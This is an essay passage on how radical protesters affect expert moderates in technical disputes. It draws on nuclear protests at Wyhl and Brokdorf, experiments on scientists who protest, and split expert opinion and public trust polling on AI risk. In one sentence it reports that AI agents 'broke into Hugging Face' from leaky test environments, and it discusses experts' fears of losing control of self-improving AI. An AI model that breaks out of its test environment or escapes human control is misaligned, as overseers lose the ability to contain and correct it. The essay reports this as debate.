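Governments usually publish their rules for testing AI systems, unlike police files on campaigners, which are hard to examine because agencies keep them secret. But few people without training would read the rules or know what to object to. Radicals may affect moderates differently in a dispute this technical, because the moderates' influence often comes from knowing more than other people.

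### Easy and hard issues

*The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) calls a political issue easy if people respond to it from the gut, and hard if they need knowledge and interest to work out what they think. Easy issues tend to be symbolic rather than technical, to concern goals rather than methods, and to have been debated publicly for a long time. The paper's easy example was racial desegregation, and its hard one was how to get out of Vietnam. People who voted on the easy issue were no more educated, informed or politically active than people who didn't vote on issues at all.

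The same subject can be easy or hard depending on which question people ask. In the town with the incinerator, anyone can say whether children should breathe smoke, but it takes an engineer to say which filter catches the finest dust. In a dissertation on the theory, Cizmar (2011) asked whether the two kinds of issue really exist and how easily one can turn into the other. Cizmar thought political scientists had accepted the distinction without answering such questions.

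### Quiet politics

When few voters care about a technical issue, the people who know most about it often decide it. Culpepper (2011) concludes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters seldom thought about takeovers, so parties and legislatures mostly left the rules to organised managers, a pattern he calls quiet politics.

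Managers win at quiet politics because they have information that ministers lack. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of Culpepper's book, lists their main tools as lobbying and the deference that legislators and reporters show to managers' expertise. Culpepper ranks both above campaign donations. Executive pay was different because voters cared about it and few people need training to form an opinion on a chief executive's bonus.

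Campaigners with expertise can also take part in quiet politics, and many of the AI institutes do. They write evidence for officials, sit on panels and comment on drafts. They hope a few officials will trust them as much as they trust the companies.

### Two opposite claims

Two conflicting claims about radicals follow from this. One is that they hurt moderates most on technical issues, because moderates on these issues depend on seeming careful and impartial, and an official may think less of an engineer whose allies block gates. The other is that radicals help most on technical issues, because they turn a hard question into an easy moral one and so bring in a public that insiders could previously ignore.

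Suppose a committee of five councillors decides which filter the incinerator needs. Three trust the residents' association's engineer, and they vote for a filter that removes 99% of fine dust. Now suppose a blockade draws so much attention to the fumes that the full council of 21 decides instead, in front of a packed gallery. Fifteen vote for "filters now", nobody asks what kind, and the operator installs one that removes 80%. The cause has won more votes, but the engineer no longer influences which filter is installed.

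If only one of the five had trusted her, the committee would have required no filter, and the blockade would have raised the result from nothing to 80%. So radicals are most useful to expert moderates who are losing in private. The public also tends to lose interest once councillors have voted, and the operator's own experts may then decide how often anyone checks the filter.

No study seems to have tested whether flank effects differ in size or direction on technical issues, so both claims are inferences. The experiments by Dasch and colleagues are only weak evidence that moderates gain less on technical issues. Fracking is more technical than university catering, but the experiments on the two topics differed in other ways too.

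Two other studies cast some doubt on the reputation claim. In the Austrian experiment, the radicals' vandalism never made the moderates look less competent. In the study of American dams, filing formal objections took expertise, and protest evidently did not ruin the objectors' standing with regulators who had wide discretion. Neither study is conclusive, because the Austrian group chanted slogans instead of publishing research, and the other study covered only dams.

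### Nuclear power in West Germany

The West German movement against nuclear power dealt with a very technical subject, and it had its own scientists as well as activists who occupied sites. In 1975 the state of Baden-Württemberg began work on a reactor at Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine. Local people occupied the site the next day. Police cleared it with water cannon two days later, but protesters retook it after a large rally that weekend and held it for about eight months.

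Winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would spoil their grapes, a harm their neighbours could picture without knowing any physics. While campaigning on this simpler concern, the occupiers also ran a kind of evening school on the site, where they learned about radiation and energy from scientists' lectures.

In March 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the building permit on the technical ground that the design had no shell to contain a burst reactor vessel. Critical scientists had already helped the objectors, and that November people from the movement founded the Öko-Institut in Freiburg so that citizens' groups would have independent scientists to call on.

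The protests at Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe, were more violent. From the autumn of 1976, some demonstrators tried to storm the fenced site, and the police used tear gas and water cannon against them. About 100,000 people demonstrated there in February 1981 despite a ban, and there were clashes again.

| | Wyhl | Brokdorf |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known protest | Occupation by local people and students, 1975 | Clashes at the fence, 1976 and 1981 |
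| What the courts did | Withdrew the permit in 1977, then restored it on appeal in 1982 | Halted work from late 1976, largely over nuclear waste, then let it resume in 1981 |
| What happened to the plant | The state never built it | It ran from 1986 to the end of 2021 |

Without the occupation at Wyhl, construction might have been far along before the Freiburg court ruled. The court also needed the technical argument from experts who opposed the plant, without which it would have had nothing to rule on. That argument lost on appeal, but the state still didn't build the plant. By then, a reactor at Wyhl would have been politically damaging, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected.

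Gorleben, a third site, is the clearest example of a hard issue turning into an easy one. In 1979 the government of Lower Saxony invited critical and supportive experts to debate a nuclear reprocessing plant planned there, while a huge demonstration gathered in Hanover. The state's premier, Ernst Albrecht, concluded that the plant could be made safe but that he could not get it through politically.

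Brokdorf suggests that violence adds little to this. The occupation at Wyhl was the more popular protest and stopped the plant there, while the clashes at Brokdorf did not stop the plant they targeted. The state's determination and the different regions may explain much of that gap. The Brokdorf demonstrators did win moderates a legal protection in 1985, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the authorities may not ban a whole demonstration merely because they expect violence from a minority.

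The radicals did not spoil the experts' reputation either. The Öko-Institut grew out of a movement that had occupied a building site, and it went on to advise German ministries. Its 1980 study of economic growth without oil and uranium had "Energiewende" (energy transition) in the title, a term that later became the name of national policy. But the institute's reputation took years to build, and it published research instead of blocking gates. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, public opposition led the government to close Germany's reactors.

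The French case shows the risk of generalizing from one country. French campaigners also occupied sites and had physicists who criticized nuclear power, but France still built dozens of reactors. Its campaigners had fewer ways to use the courts or a state government against the plants.

### Scientists who join protests

Studying experts who join the radicals is a harder test of the reputation claim than studying experts who only share their cause. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave more than 2,800 American adults a mock newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil and gas drilling. They varied whether scientists joined or endorsed the protest, and whether it was a legal march or civil disobedience. They then asked people about drilling, the activists, the protesting scientist and environmental science in general, according to Euronews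 (2025).

People supported the activists more when they marched legally, as in most such experiments. The scientists' involvement did not change support for the activists or views on drilling, and it did not lower the credibility of environmental scientists. With three equal groups, the experiment would reliably have detected a loss of credibility of about 0.13 standard deviations, so any damage is probably small. Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests* concludes that scientists can protest without much risk, but also without much benefit to the cause.

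Milder advocacy may even help a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) had nearly 1,000 Dutch people read either a neutral or an advocating text about planting more greenery in gardens. Their later summary is titled *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*. However, this was an easy subject for advocacy because few people oppose greener gardens.

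A scientist's credibility may depend more on which policy they recommend than on whether they recommend one. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) covers an experiment at George Mason University which found that scientists could engage in several kinds of advocacy without losing credibility, but that a scientist who called for more nuclear power plants did lose some. People evidently mind advocacy less when they agree with it or when the recommendation is uncontroversial.

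All of these experiments are about climate and the environment, where scientists largely agree, so a scientist who protests is expressing a view that most colleagues share. AI researchers are more divided, and people might see one who joins a blockade as biased. The experiments also measured only the views of the public, and an official deciding whom to invite to a closed meeting may be harder to reassure. Finnerty (2026) has studied how scientists who protest try to keep their professional standing, which suggests that these scientists do not take it for granted.

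### Experts on both sides of AI risk

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a warning that would have sounded radical a few years earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) considers what happens if AI takes over the work of improving AI. A few thousand people now do that work at the leading companies. Because AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more people, and these systems would help build better successors. This feedback could compress years of progress into months or less, which is the intelligence explosion of the title.

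Who signed matters as much as the argument. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind today's AI. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz also signed, in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026).

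Chan and his co-authors hedge almost every claim. They write that "preliminary evidence" points to an explosion and that "some experts" expect full automation within a few years. Olson (2026), in *Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they call the explosion far from certain and say that too little computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent it. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, notes that they still say losing control of such systems could, at the extreme, mean human extinction.

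Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with nearly all of this. He has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He says the agents that broke into Hugging Face did what OpenAI had asked, in badly designed test environments that leaked, and that such incidents are entirely preventable (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He worries more that the big companies will use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors.

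LeCun also doubts that language models are a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he told an audience in Paris, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He was still skeptical in late November, when an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, produced with the company's model. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun responded by asking why no AI could yet drive a car as a teenager can.

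Less famous researchers are also split. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them divided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of runaway improvement, while others see it as closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

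Experts on both sides have something to gain. LeCun runs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models, so he benefits if people think language models are a dead end. Scientists at AI companies might benefit from rules that their employers can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Cynics also say that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the product is. LeCun, though a critic of Amodei, calls such warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, and the polls suggest he may be right.

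### Whom the public trusts about AI

Most people can't judge whether research tasks will resist automation, so they have to decide whom to believe. They seem to trust academics more than anyone who sells AI. CARMA, a media-analysis firm, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), university researchers were also among the sources people trusted on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody. The institute funds PauseAI, so it would have welcomed this result.

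Issuing warnings has not made company heads popular. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives Amodei a rating of −33 among voters and Altman −51. But a CNBC poll described in unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭* (2026) found that Americans aged 18 to 34 distrusted Amodei more than Altman, by about 75% to 70%.

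Surveys from 2023 to 2025 found that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general (ScienceBlog, *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*). The main reason was fear that AI scientists' work has dangerous unintended consequences. Someone with this fear may distrust AI scientists as a group but still agree with the ones who say that AI is dangerous.

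Governments fare no better. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of people who don't trust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who do. On this measure, the federal government scored −28, AI companies −14, and schools and universities −3.

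In these polls, people want independent oversight of AI. Quinnipiac University found 86% in favour of independent safety standards, even if they slow development. In the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. A think tank that calls for outside auditors is therefore proposing something popular, and it already has the kind of reputation the public respects, so expert moderates have more to lose from radicals than PauseAI does.

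Trust in experts could also come to depend on party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans are not polarised about AI, but that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If scientists become the public face of the campaign, trust in the campaign could also divide by party.

### Whether AI is an easy or a hard issue

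For decades, films have presented audiences with a simple version of the question of whether AI might escape human control. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Chan and colleagues want governments to ask questions as hard as those about reactor design, such as what share of a company's research its own AI systems now do.

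Radicals have therefore not had to make AI an easy issue for the public to grasp, so they have less to contribute than the occupiers of Wyhl did. The technical side of AI still gets little public attention, and a blockade does little to explain it. AI companies know far more about their own models than any minister does, which is the advantage Culpepper describes. The White House accord looks much like an arrangement between insiders, although it came after a summer in which AI drew wide public attention.

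The public can reach the wrong answer even when an issue is made easy to judge. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe had fallen to 27% by 2020, IPS Journal reports, although about 88% of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was. People judged the companies and regulators rather than the genetics. Campaigners who think the danger from AI is real would welcome a similar public reaction to AI, while LeCun would say that this is what he fears.

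### Whether expert warnings make radicals look less extreme

Expert warnings probably do make the radicals' beliefs look less extreme. Stop AI's banner says that AI will kill everyone, and the people who invented the technology now say in print that it could. The experts' proposals have also moved closer to the protesters'. Chan and colleagues ask for auditors inside the companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. This is recognisably the same sort of request as PauseAI's, though it stops short of a halt. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 30% of Americans chose the option of stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

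Trusted experts can make the radicals' agenda more credible, but they do much less to make the radicals' tactics acceptable. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, those tactics affected support for the moderates more than the radicals' agenda did. Stuart Russell testified for the defense at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, and she was still convicted. But jurors have to apply the law, so the verdict doesn't show whether his testimony improved their opinion of her.

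If radicals look less extreme, moderates gain less by contrast and lose less by association. Suppose the county's chief doctor says the incinerator's fumes may be killing people, and that this halves both effects on the town's donations. If people can tell the two groups apart, the moderates' gain from the blockade hardly changes, falling from $60,000 to $57,500. If people confuse them, a loss of $15,000 becomes a gain of $20,000. Most of the public probably confuses the AI groups, so expert warnings may help moderates more than they hurt them. The halving is invented, though, and a doctor's warning would not halve people's disgust at violence such as a petrol bombing.

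Radicals can also undo the benefit of experts' caution. The September paper says an explosion may never come, so its credibility would suffer little if 2028 passed without one. A radical's banner has no room for that uncertainty. If nothing happens, people who remember the banner may conclude that the experts were wrong too, and moderates who had only asked for audits would then have to explain a prediction they never made.
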